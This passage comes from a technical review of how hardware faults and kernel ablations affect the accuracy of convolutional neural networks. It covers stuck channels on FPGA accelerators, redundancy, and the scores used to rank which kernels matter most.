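Gambardella and colleagues also fixed pairs of channels in layer 0 of the 1-bit network, as a broken unit would when the folding factor is 2. Under the remainder rule, the largest loss came from a fault in unit 30, which computes channels 30 and 62. With both channels stuck at −1, accuracy fell from 79.22% to 74.82%.

The remainder rule puts only 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs of channels on the same unit. The most damaging pair was channels 24 and 38, which the rule assigns to different units. If they shared a unit, its failure would lower accuracy by 12.36 points, to 66.86%.

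No single channel stuck at −1 lowered accuracy by more than 3.92 points in any layer of this network, so two of them would lower it by at most 7.84 points if their losses added up. The pair lowered it by at least 4.5 points more than that.

Thresholds can produce such an effect. Suppose a kernel in the next layer has a total 5 above its threshold, and each stuck channel lowers the total by 3. One stuck channel leaves the total above the threshold, so the kernel's output stays the same. Two lower the total by 6, and the output switches. Another possible explanation is that the two kernels whose channels are stuck detect similar features, so the network can lose either one but not both. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

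The average loss grew as Gambardella and colleagues used fewer units, each computing more channels. Finding the worst group of channels also takes longer when more channels share a unit. With four channels per unit, there are 635,376 possible groups, which their FPGA would need about 59 hours to test for each stuck value. Deciding in advance which channels share a unit can reduce the loss, but this requires testing the combinations first.

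### The same network, trained again

Zahid and colleagues trained the three CIFAR-10 networks again and repeated the single-channel tests on an FPGA. They wanted to improve on ordinary training by simulating faults during training, and they used ordinarily trained networks as the baseline. The two sets of ordinarily trained networks gave very different results. The losses below are for the worst channel at its worst value.

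| Weights / channel values | Gambardella and colleagues | Zahid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit / 1 bit | 79.22% to 73.01% (−6.21 points) | 84.57% to 50.83% (−33.74 points) |
| 1 bit / 2 bits | 82.66% to 71.85% (−10.81 points) | 87.46% to 64.41% (−23.05 points) |
| 2 bits / 2 bits | 84.29% to 74.18% (−10.11 points) | 88.25% to 67.98% (−20.27 points) |

All the retrained networks were more accurate without faults but lost more accuracy when a fault was present. The 1-bit network lost the least in Gambardella and colleagues' tests and the most in Zahid and colleagues', so neither paper supports a rule about which precision is safest.

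In both 1-bit networks, the worst channel was in layer 1 and stuck at +1. The retrained network apparently had very few channels this bad. Its worst channel outside layer 1 lowered accuracy by 8.24 points. Zahid and colleagues report that the accuracies under fault had a variance of 1.211. If that figure covers all 3,840 combinations of channel and value, at most four can have lowered accuracy as much as the worst one did, because more would have made the variance larger.

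The architecture, images and injected errors were the same, so the gap must come from the trained weights. The random start of training may not explain the gap, because Zahid and colleagues also used newer training software, and their 1-bit network was five points more accurate without faults. Training several networks with the same recipe but different random starts would separate the effect of the random start from that of the recipe. Until someone does this, a worst-case figure describes one set of trained weights and may be far off for the next version of the same network.

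Zahid and colleagues' table for the 1-bit network has columns for "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1". The 0 is the stored bit, which represents −1 rather than zero. The experiment therefore silenced no kernels, and the accuracy losses of up to 8.24 points in the "stuck at 0" column don't measure the effect of silencing one.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. The same 1-bit architecture lost at most 1.58 points on photographs of house numbers and 2.22 points on traffic signs. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, the accuracy of a different low-precision network fell from 54.16% to 22.80% with one stuck channel. Zahid and colleagues simulated the ImageNet test on graphics processors.

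They also simulated a fault in the links between layers, which in FINN fixes one pixel position in all channels instead of all positions in one channel. This fault was much less harmful than a stuck channel for the 1-bit network, whose accuracy fell to 79.83%. The network with two-bit channel values and one-bit weights fell to 64.93%, about as much harm as a stuck channel caused.

### Faults inside the arithmetic

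A defect can also affect a single multiplier. In *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) built Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, NVDLA, on an FPGA and added circuits that replace a multiplier's output with a constant. Their version has 64 multipliers in eight groups and ran ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network that is 75.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 without faults. As with FINN, the faults were emulated on a real chip.

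In 210 injections into randomly chosen multipliers, the loss grew with the number of faulty multipliers. When Masar and colleagues disabled one multiplier at a time, some positions were more sensitive than others, with no clear pattern. The most sensitive was the last multiplier in the group they call MAC 1.

Masar and colleagues fixed multipliers at 0, 1 or −1, and the multipliers that were sensitive at one constant were also sensitive at the others. The stuck value had a strong effect in FINN, but 1 was the largest value a channel could hold in those networks. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers can be as large as 16,384, so all three of Masar and colleagues' constants are practically zero on that scale. They therefore tested what happens when a multiplier's contribution disappears, and a multiplier stuck at a large value could do much more harm.

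The size of the error also explains why accuracy fell by less than 1% when Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, simulated an array of 128 × 128 units with 5% of them (about 800) faulty. For 8-bit arithmetic, they allowed faults only in circuits that affect the two lowest bits, where the largest possible error is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Of the 878 possible stuck-at faults in their 8-bit multiplier and adder, 24 are of this harmless kind. They count the other 854 as critical and recommend switching off units that have them.

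In *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite extreme, a small processor whose only multiplier computes every product in every convolutional layer. They simulated the multiplier gate by gate and fixed one of its wires at 0 or 1. Over 1,174 such faults, each tested on 2,000 pictures, the accuracy of 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 72.70 percentage points. Most faults either did little harm or reduced the network to guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. MobileNet's accuracy averaged 17.89% under fault, compared with 91.60% without. That average would result if about one fault in ten did nothing and the rest reduced the network to guessing.

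Simulating the circuit can reveal damage that simpler software tests miss. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), which presents a fault simulator for systolic arrays, notes that one flipped bit in a hardware register can corrupt several output bits, whereas software tests often change only one. The damage spreads further in Porsia and colleagues' processor because a single broken wire affects all the kernels, leaving no working channels to compensate.

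## Why do large networks survive the loss of one kernel but not of a chosen few?

Silencing one kernel in a large network usually lowers its accuracy by less than a percentage point, but silencing ten or twenty well-chosen ones can make the network useless. The evidence comes from ablation studies, in which researchers set channels to zero or to their mean value in software rather than testing faulty hardware. The studies therefore do not cover a channel stuck at a large value, which can do much more harm.

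### An average over 365 classes hides the damage

Zhou and colleagues silenced kernels one at a time in AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and in ResNet-18. They trained both networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They plot results for three layers of the AlexNet trained on Places. In those layers, silencing a single kernel never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

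One kernel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The test set has 200 pictures of each scene, or 73,000 in all, so the overall drop is roughly 146 more wrong answers. Youth hostels account for 46 of them and bedrooms for 30. The other 363 classes account for the remaining 70, or about one for every five classes.

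Another kernel responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, but this adds only 0.14 points to the overall drop. For more than half of the kernels in the last layer, removing the kernel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Luck probably inflates some of these class losses, because each is the largest among 365 classes. If silencing a harmless kernel changed 20 of the 200 answers in each class, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the largest drop would be about 7 points. A drop of 10 points is not far above that, but drops of 23 and 50 points are well above it. The damaged classes also match what the kernels respond to. Losing the waterfall kernel hurt accuracy most on waterfalls, but also on classes such as fountains and hot springs.

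Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of all the channels in a layer, one mixture at a time. The largest drops in accuracy on a single class were smaller than when they removed single kernels, so information about a class is concentrated to some extent in particular kernels.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a device that processes some classes more often than others. If half of its pictures show bedrooms, losing the bed kernel lowers its accuracy across all pictures by about 7.5 points through errors on the bedrooms alone.

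Measuring damage class by class also settles an apparent disagreement over the importance of kernels that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that these kernels matter no more to a network's overall performance than others, and suggested that they might even be harmful. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding for overall accuracy, but found that removing the same kernels tended to cause the largest drops in accuracy on individual classes. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly they relate to the tail in one picture of a Birman cat. Removing the top-ranked channels affected the predicted probability of "Birman" more than removing low-ranked ones, and the ranking also worked for other pictures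 of the breed.

### Ten kernels out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou looked for the kernels that matter most to overall accuracy in Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 kernels that sorts images into the thousand classes of ImageNet. They scored each kernel by its average contribution to accuracy when combined with many sets of other kernels, then removed the highest-scoring ones and tested the network on 25,000 images.

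| Kernels removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | about chance (0.1%) |
| 20 at random | no change |

The top 20 kernels make up 0.12% of the total. A random set of 20 has only a 2% chance of including any of them, and an 11% chance of including any of the top 100. The harmless random removal therefore shows that the network can lose a few ordinary kernels, but it gives little evidence about the effect of losing critical ones.

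Ordinary kernels matter when many are lost together. When Ghorbani and Zou removed kernels at random, the network broke down after losing about 10% of them, or 1,700. On average, a random set of that size includes two of the top 20 kernels. The network still scored 38% without its top ten, so losing two of the top 20 would probably not break it, and much of the damage must come from the other kernels.

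Ghorbani and Zou do not report how much accuracy falls when each top kernel is removed alone. Removing the first ten together lowers accuracy by 36 points, so if they are removed in sequence, at least one removal must lower it by 3.6 points or more. Either Inception-v3 has a single kernel more important than any in the AlexNet layers above, or each loss makes the next one more harmful.

When Morcos and colleagues removed more and more channels from a network for CIFAR-10, setting the channels to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means. We would expect the opposite from the formula in the previous section, by which replacing a channel with its mean, as Ghorbani and Zou do, gives a smaller mean squared error than setting it to zero.

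A possible reason is that channels are often zero after ReLU. Suppose one position in a channel holds 0 for nine pictures out of ten and 10 for the tenth, so its mean is 1. Replacing the value with 0 gives a mean squared error of 10 but leaves it exactly right for nine pictures. Replacing it with 1 lowers the error to 9 but changes the value for every picture. A hardware fault that zeroes the same kernels in Inception-v3 could therefore do either more or less harm than Ghorbani and Zou measured.

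### Random losses cancel and chosen ones add up

A network gives the right answer as long as the correct label's score is ahead of every other score. For a given picture, some kernels increase that lead and others reduce it. Suppose the lead is 5, and each kernel contributes either +0.5 or −0.5, equally often. Silencing 20 random kernels changes the lead by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2, so the answer changes about 1% of the time. Silencing 11 kernels that each contribute +0.5 lowers the lead by 5.5, so the answer always changes. In a real network contributions don't simply add up, but the example shows that a chosen set can be far more harmful than a random one even if no single kernel is exceptional.

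Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, chose kernels separately for each picture. They considered 5,484 kernels in an earlier Inception network. For each of 100 ImageNet pictures, they ranked the kernels by how much of the prediction passes through them, then silenced them from the highest-ranked down until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 kernels on average. Only three pictures required more than ten, and the maximum was 16.

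The effect depended on which kernels were silenced. When Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the kernels by a different score, silencing the top ten changed the label of only five pictures out of 100. Their result doesn't mean that four faults would ruin the network, because the kernels differ from picture to picture, whereas a permanent fault disables the same ones every time. A changed label is also not always wrong, because some of the original labels may have been wrong.

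Losing a kernel lowers accuracy on the whole test set only if that kernel supports the right answer for many kinds of pictures. Many of the critical kernels in Inception-v3 are in early layers and respond to simple properties, such as white versus black or vertical stripes. Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise found kernels for glare and for red regions that influenced the labels of quite different pictures.

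Other kernels matter for one class only. Ghorbani and Zou searched for them after setting aside the 20% of kernels that contributed most to overall accuracy, and found them mostly in deeper layers. Silencing the ten kernels most important for carousels lowered accuracy on that class to 20% (five of 25 test pictures), and silencing the top 20 lowered it to 8% (two of 25), while overall accuracy stayed intact. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing the five most informative kernels for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference.

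### Redundancy

The most common explanation for why a network survives the loss of one kernel is redundancy, meaning that other kernels carry the same information. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in three networks trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, including MobileNetV2, a compact design for devices with little computing power. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured how much each removal increased the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss rises when a network assigns less probability to the correct class.

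They then tried to rebuild each missing channel from eight other channels in the same layer. When removing a channel had a noticeable effect, the rebuilt channel reduced the damage in 84.3% of cases, and the median recovery was 68.7%. Most of the information in a typical channel is therefore also available from other channels in its layer.

A faulty device doesn't rebuild anything, however. Suppose channel k is close to a mixture of two others, a_k ≈ 0.6·a_1 + 0.4·a_2. In the notation of the first section, the term that kernel j of the next layer loses is

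u_jk ∗ a_k ≈ (0.6·u_jk) ∗ a_1 + (0.4·u_jk) ∗ a_2

The next layer could make up for the loss by adding 0.6·u_jk to its slice for channel 1 and 0.4·u_jk to its slice for channel 2. Retraining can find such weights, but a fault leaves the old weights in place. The network then gives the right answer only if the remaining terms happen to be enough.

In experiments, retraining has repaired much of the damage. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabled a quarter of the kernels in one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a network for ImageNet with 16 convolutional layers. After one pass through the training data, its top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct label is among the five highest scores) was again within one point of the original. With about 80% of the layer's kernels disabled, retraining still brought it to within four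 points. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) reports that EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, regained its accuracy of 87% on CIFAR-100 after pruning in its last layers and a few more passes through the training data.

Removing two units together is a better test of redundancy under a fault, because it needs no retraining. Meyes and colleagues did this in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits. Removing some pairs did more damage than the total from removing each unit separately, as also happened with a pair of channels in Gambardella and colleagues' FINN network. In one of Meyes and colleagues' pairs, each unit could compensate for the loss of the other, since the network still recognised more than half of the pictures of one digit after losing either unit but misread them after losing both.

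### Some layers have less to spare

In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues silenced groups of kernels with similar weights, amounting to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of a layer. If similar kernels can compensate for each other's loss, removing them together should prevent that compensation. The damage depended strongly on the layer and was greatest in the layers they number 33 and 46. These are probably the 11th and 15th convolutional layers, since the numbering seems to count other steps too. In layer 40, between these two, removing 25% did hardly more harm than removing 10%.

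Meyes and colleagues suggest that the information in the other layers is also present elsewhere in the network, unlike the information in layers 33 and 46. They did not compare the groups of similar kernels with random groups of the same size, so the similarity may not have mattered.

The depth of the most sensitive layers varies across these studies. Morcos and colleagues found early layers more important than late ones in all three of their networks, and the top 100 kernels of Inception-v3 also tend to be in early layers. In VGG-19 the most sensitive layers are deep, and in the FINN network they come right after the first layer. A designer therefore has to test a specific network to find out which of its layers to protect.

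### Width and training

Each kernel could matter less when a layer has more of them. The first hidden layer of Meyes and colleagues' network for handwritten digits has only 20 units. Losing one of them lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, from 94.6% to about 50%, although losing any one of four others had little effect.

*Frivolous Units* (2019) compares networks of different widths and reports that the number of units that duplicate others, or that can be removed without much effect, tends to grow faster than the network. For example, if doubling a layer from 100 to 200 kernels raises the number of dispensable ones from 40 to 100, a random fault hits a dispensable kernel 50% of the time instead of 40%. Losing a critical kernel can still do just as much damage, so greater width may improve the average result of a fault without improving the worst.

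*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) varies the number of kernels while holding the number of weights fixed. It keeps only 38 weights in the first layer of a small convolutional network that detects attacks on connected devices. The network's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally, averaged 0.067 when the weights were concentrated in 13 kernels and 0.225 when each of 38 kernels had one weight. Both scores are poor and varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that the number of working kernels matters in its own right.

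Networks of equal width can also differ in how much they depend on single kernels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same layers on CIFAR-10, varying the random initial weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. When they silenced channels in random order, the five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy longer than the five that did worst. Networks that memorised shuffled labels were more fragile still, and networks trained with batch normalisation were more robust than those trained without it.

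This does not contradict the result for the retrained FINN networks, which were more accurate but less robust, because Zahid and colleagues looked for the worst stuck channel instead of removing channels at random.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random units or channels at each step, should encourage redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a small network, to classify faces. The version trained with dropout was less accurate (95% instead of 98%) but withstood the removal of important kernels better, though it still failed completely without its top 30. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of the last convolutional layer. Silencing kernels in that layer then did much less class damage, but silencing kernels in the layer before it did more, so dropout had moved some of the dependence on single kernels to the earlier layer.

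### Do shortcuts help?

In a residual network, the shortcut around a block leaves another path open when a fault hits the block. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) tests this by deleting whole layers. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, because every later layer then received unfamiliar input. Deleting the layers of one block in a residual network, but keeping its shortcut, did not reduce accuracy to chance. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, also note that only residual networks tolerate the removal of layers in this way.

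Losing a layer is much worse than losing a kernel, and a network without shortcuts can survive losing a kernel. AlexNet has no shortcuts, yet silencing any single kernel in the layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shortcuts may still reduce the damage from a silenced kernel, but comparing AlexNet with ResNet-18 cannot show this, because the two also differ in depth, width and training. Testing this would require training the same network with and without shortcuts and silencing each kernel in both.

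## Can the most important kernels be identified before a fault occurs?

Anyone with a copy of a network can find its most important kernels before a fault occurs by disabling each kernel in turn and measuring how far accuracy falls. Scores that need less computation estimate the same damage from the weights or from a single pass through the data. The best of these scores agree closely with the direct measurement over all kernels, but they can still miss the few that matter most. A ranking made for one kind of fault may also be wrong for another.

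### Silencing every kernel in turn

Measuring the effect of disabling each kernel in a network with N kernels takes N + 1 runs of the test set, including one without a fault. For the clothing network, with 80 kernels and 10,000 test pictures, this requires about 800,000 passes through the network. In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues ranked the 4,224 kernels of VGG-16 this way, after adapting the network to distinguish 200 bird species. One round of ranking on the nearly 6,000 training pictures for that task takes about 25 million passes.

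They say this takes too much computation for pruning, which needs a new ranking after each removal. Single faults require only one ranking per trained network, and it can be computed faster because silencing a kernel leaves the outputs of all earlier layers unchanged. VGG-16 has 8.9 million pairs of kernels, though, and each pair would need its own run of the test set.

The loss often changes when a kernel's failure leaves accuracy the same. If silencing a kernel lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the network's answer is still right, but the usual loss, −ln p, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Comparing the importance of two kernels therefore takes fewer pictures with the loss than with accuracy.

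When Molchanov and colleagues pruned the kernels whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, the network stayed more accurate than when they preferred kernels whose removal lowered the loss. Most pruning scores therefore ignore the direction of the change. This is a drawback for studying faults, because a kernel whose failure would improve the network can rank as high as one whose failure would damage it.

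In the bird network, importance tended to decline with depth, and layers followed by pooling were more important than the others. But every layer had some kernels near the top of the overall ranking and some near the bottom, so knowing the layer is not enough to pick out the critical kernels.

### Scores from weights and activity

The simplest score is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a kernel's weights:

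‖w_k‖₁ = Σ |w_k|

The L1 norm of a kernel is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For the example kernel in the first section, it is 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 17. The idea is that a kernel with large weights produces large outputs, so disabling it should change the next layer's input more. But the norm doesn't account for how the next layer uses those outputs. Multiplying a kernel's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the matching slices in the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the kernel's norm ten times larger. Batch normalisation makes the norm even less informative because it rescales each channel.

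Class selectivity measures how much more strongly a kernel responds to one class than to the rest:

(x̄_k − x̄_rest) / (x̄_k + x̄_rest)

Here x̄_k is the kernel's mean output on pictures of class k, and x̄_rest is its mean output on all other pictures. A kernel that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on other scenes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A kernel that responds to only one class scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues compared both scores with the measured damage in the AlexNet trained on Places. Kernels with a larger L1 norm tended to cause a larger drop both in overall accuracy and on the class they damaged most. More selective kernels also tended to cause more damage to single classes, but a smaller drop in overall accuracy.

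The L1 norm does worse in other networks. The 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues uses a similar measure, the average squared weight, and compares rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between weight size and the measured change in loss was 0.57 within the layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but only 0.17 to 0.36 in networks adapted from ImageNet to birds or flowers. This is probably because adaptation changes the weights only slightly, so a kernel that was useful for recognising trucks keeps its large weights even if it contributes little to recognising birds.

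### Estimating the change in loss from its slope

A better score uses the gradient ∂L/∂a, which is the rate at which the loss L changes when a channel value a rises slightly. If the loss followed a straight line all the way down to a = 0, silencing the channel would change it by

ΔL ≈ −Σ a · ∂L/∂a

where the sum runs over all positions in the channel. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so papers call it a Taylor score. Suppose a channel has two positions, with values 2 and 3 and gradients −0.1 and 0.05. The estimate is −(2 × (−0.1) + 3 × 0.05) = 0.05, a small rise in the loss. One forward and one backward pass per picture give the gradients for every kernel at once, whereas the direct method needs thousands of forward passes per picture.

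After training, positive and negative values of this sum nearly cancel across pictures, so Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value for each picture before averaging. In the bird network, the score's correlation with the measured ranking within a layer averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Across layers the correlation was only 0.14, but rescaling the scores layer by layer raised it to 0.73. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the score's correlation within layers was about the same as that of weight size (0.58 against 0.57).

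Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, improved the score by taking it after batch normalisation. With the scale γ and shift β from the first section, it becomes

(γ · ∂L/∂γ + β · ∂L/∂β)²

The expression in brackets is the same sum of a · ∂L/∂a, but for the normalised channel. They silenced individual kernels in three ImageNet networks to measure the true change in loss. The table gives the rank correlations across all the layers they tested.

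| Network | Weight size | 2016 Taylor score | 2019 Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.287 | 0.965 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 0.812 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.472 | 0.932 |

In ResNet-18, taking the score before normalisation instead of after it lowered the correlation for the first convolution in each block from 0.955 to 0.275. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a zeroed convolution still leaves a constant after normalisation, so a score taken before that step corresponds to a different fault.

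### A high correlation can hide the critical kernels

Protecting a network against faults requires identifying its most important kernels, whereas pruning requires identifying the ones it can do without. A rank correlation over all kernels is little help in judging whether a method finds the most important ones. If the top 20 of VGG-16's 4,224 kernels swapped places with 20 from the middle of a perfect ranking, the new ranking would miss every one of the top 20, but its correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.99.

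The Taylor score is also most likely to fail on kernels with a large effect, because it uses only the slope of the loss, and the loss is not linear. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, its output for the correct one is higher by z = 6, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), or about 0.002. The slope at z = 6 is about −0.0025, so for a kernel that contributes 8 to z, the score predicts that silencing it will raise the loss by 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Silencing it actually lowers z to −2, which makes the answer wrong and raises the loss by 2.1, about a hundred times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the loss is nearly flat when the network is confident in the correct answer, but gets much steeper as z falls.

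The 2019 results are somewhat reassuring. The Pearson correlation, which depends heavily on the largest values, was 0.925 for ResNet-101 and 0.967 for DenseNet-201, so the Taylor score probably identified most of the kernels with large effects in those two networks. For VGG-11 it was 0.798, despite the nearly perfect rank correlation. A sensible procedure would be to choose a few hundred candidates by Taylor score and disable each one in turn, then do the same with a random sample of the remaining kernels to check whether the score missed any with large effects.

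### Two identical kernels

All these scores rate kernels one at a time. *OrthoReg* (2020) notes that pruning methods usually add up such scores to rate a group, which assumes that kernels are independent, although kernels within a layer are highly correlated. This assumption hurts pruning in practice. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining it in 2019, rankings computed once at the start did clearly worse than rankings recomputed after each step.

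The direct method, which silences one kernel at a time and measures the drop in accuracy, can miss the importance of kernels that duplicate each other. As an extreme example, suppose kernels A and B are identical, and the network's accuracy is 80% if at least one of them works and 50% if neither does. Silencing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy, so both get a score of zero, although losing both lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points.

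The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a group's reward among its members, handles this case. Let V(S) be the accuracy when only the kernels in set S work. The Shapley value of kernel i, among N kernels, is

φ_i = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The result equals the average rise in accuracy when i is switched on, taken over all orders in which the kernels can be switched on one at a time. For example, suppose there are two kernels, A and B, and either one alone raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, but adding the other has no further effect. Each kernel then adds 30 points in one order and 0 in the other, so each averages 15 points, and the two averages add up to the full 30-point gain.

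Which of the two numbers to use depends on the fault. If a fault skips only one kernel, zero is correct, and backing up A would be a waste. If the processing element that computes both channels breaks, accuracy falls by 30 points, which the direct scores don't predict. The Shapley value isn't exact here either, because it averages over sets in which most of the network is missing, which no single fault would cause. A designer who knows which channels share a unit can measure the exact loss by silencing those channels together.

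The number of sets doubles with each added kernel, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders. They start from the full network and remove kernels one at a time. Once accuracy collapses, they stop and count the remaining contributions as zero. They also stop sampling kernels that are clearly inside or outside the top 100, which cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11 in a test on SqueezeNet.

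For Inception-v3 this took 3,000 random orders and 21 hours on 100 machines. Most orders ended before 1,500 removals, which suggests about 4.5 million tests of 128 pictures each, although Ghorbani and Zou report 45 million passes. By the lower count, the method needs 576 million picture passes, which is close to the 430 million needed to silence each of the 17,216 kernels in turn and test the network on 25,000 pictures.

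The effort was worthwhile for finding groups of critical kernels. In the tests on single classes described earlier, the sets found by the Shapley ranking did more damage when removed than those found by the direct method, weight size or the size of a kernel's output. Reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy took twice as many removals with the score of Dhamdhere and colleagues as with the Shapley ranking.

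### HarDNN

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, rank channels specifically for hardware faults. They consider a particle strike that corrupts one multiplication and so makes one value in one channel wrong. The vulnerability of a channel is the product of two probabilities:

V = (chance that the error starts in this channel) × (chance that it then changes the answer)

The first factor is the channel's share of the network's multiplications, on the assumption that memory has its own protection. Suppose channel A does 2% of the multiplications and 1% of its errors change the answer, while channel B does 0.1% of the multiplications and 10% of its errors change the answer. Multiplying the two factors gives a vulnerability of 0.0002 for A and 0.0001 for B, so A ranks higher even though B is ten times as sensitive.

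To measure the second factor, they simulated errors in 11 combinations of network and dataset, using only pictures that the fault-free network labelled correctly. An error rarely produces a wrong label, so measuring how often this happens takes many trials. For AlexNet they simulated 12,288 errors in each of its 1,152 channels, or about 14 million in all. They propose measuring the average absolute change in loss instead, because every error then provides some information. With this measure, 256 errors per channel in ResNet-50 gave almost the same result as 2,048.

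The ranking was estimated on 80% of the pictures and checked against errors injected on the other 20%. The channels were sorted by estimated vulnerability, and their shares of the total were added up to form a curve. The average gap between this curve and the one from the held-out pictures was 0.004 when vulnerability was measured by the change in loss and 0.006 when it was measured by wrong labels. Of six shortcuts that need no injected errors, the best was the average size of the gradient. Its gap was 0.067, but it took 2.5 hours instead of 35.5 for ResNet-50.

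On average, 30% of the channels accounted for 76% of the wrong answers. Vulnerability is concentrated, but much less than in Inception-v3, where disabling 20 of the 17,216 kernels can stop the network from working at all. Part of the difference must come from the type of fault, since one wrong value is far milder than a missing channel.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose protecting the most vulnerable channels by computing them twice and comparing the results. In SqueezeNet, covering 90% of the errors that change the answer takes less than 30% more multiplications. In every network they studied, the share of errors covered grew faster than the added computation, though often by a smaller margin than in SqueezeNet. The comparison only detects an error, so the rest of the system has to handle it.

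The ranking doesn't apply directly to skipped kernels. If a fault disturbs the counter of the loop over kernels, a kernel with many multiplications is more likely to be skipped than one with few only because it takes longer to run. The first factor would have to change, and the second would have to describe the loss of a whole channel.

### Learning from a small sample of faults

In *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN* (2022), Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues predict the damage from bit flips in individual weights. They define a weight's vulnerability as the average loss of accuracy over flips of each of its bits. They simulate flips in a small random sample of weights, then train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the vulnerability of the rest. Its inputs are the weight's size, its gradient, the number of times the network uses it per picture,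 and the depth of its layer.

In a ResNet-18 with 32-bit weights, the model explained 82% of the variation in vulnerability from a sample of 0.01% of the weights (about 1,100 of 11 million). With 8-bit weights, which small devices normally use, it explained only 18% from the same share and 57% from a sample of 1%. The gradient alone did worse than predicting the average for every weight, because flipping a high bit changes a weight too much for a linear estimate to be accurate.

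Zhang and colleagues calculate that their method takes 0.21 hours instead of 733, a speed-up of 3,490 times. The gain would be much smaller for kernels, because ResNet-18 has only a few thousand of them and it is feasible to silence them all, one at a time.

### Ranking without data or weights

Neither the L1 norm nor the scale γ of batch normalisation requires images to rank kernels. Because γ is a single number per kernel, even someone who doesn't have the rest of the weights can use it. In the 2019 tests by Molchanov and colleagues, the size of γ had a correlation of 0.807 with measured importance in ResNet-101, 0.597 in DenseNet-201 and only 0.257 in VGG-11. Devices that fold the normalisation into the weights no longer store γ separately.

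Measuring a kernel's average output requires pictures but no labels, and in the bird network this average had a correlation of 0.56 within layers. Computing Taylor scores requires labelled pictures and the full weights. The direct method requires labelled pictures and a way to silence a kernel, but not reading the weights.

This last point matters for security because a fault can disable a kernel. Gaine and colleagues suggest that someone who observes a device's outputs when skips occur could learn which kernels matter. They take the early exit at the 17th kernel as a sign that someone copying the network could concentrate on the first kernels. They present this as a first insight and did not test it as an attack.

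Early exits also favour the first kernels by construction. The difference in accuracy between ending the loop after kernel k and ending it one kernel earlier is what kernel k adds to the kernels before it. This resembles Shapley sampling with a single order, 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which early kernels get the credit for anything they share with later ones. If kernels 3 and 20 were the identical pair above, kernel 3 would appear to be worth 30 points and kernel 20 nothing. Old values in memory distort the curve further. Skipping one kernel at a time would avoid the bias towards early kernels, but Gaine and colleagues tested that fault only in simulation.

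The saving would also be modest in this network. Leaving out the last 15 first-layer kernels and their slices in the second layer would reduce the number of parameters to copy by 6,630 out of 70,914, or 9%.

### How far a ranking carries over

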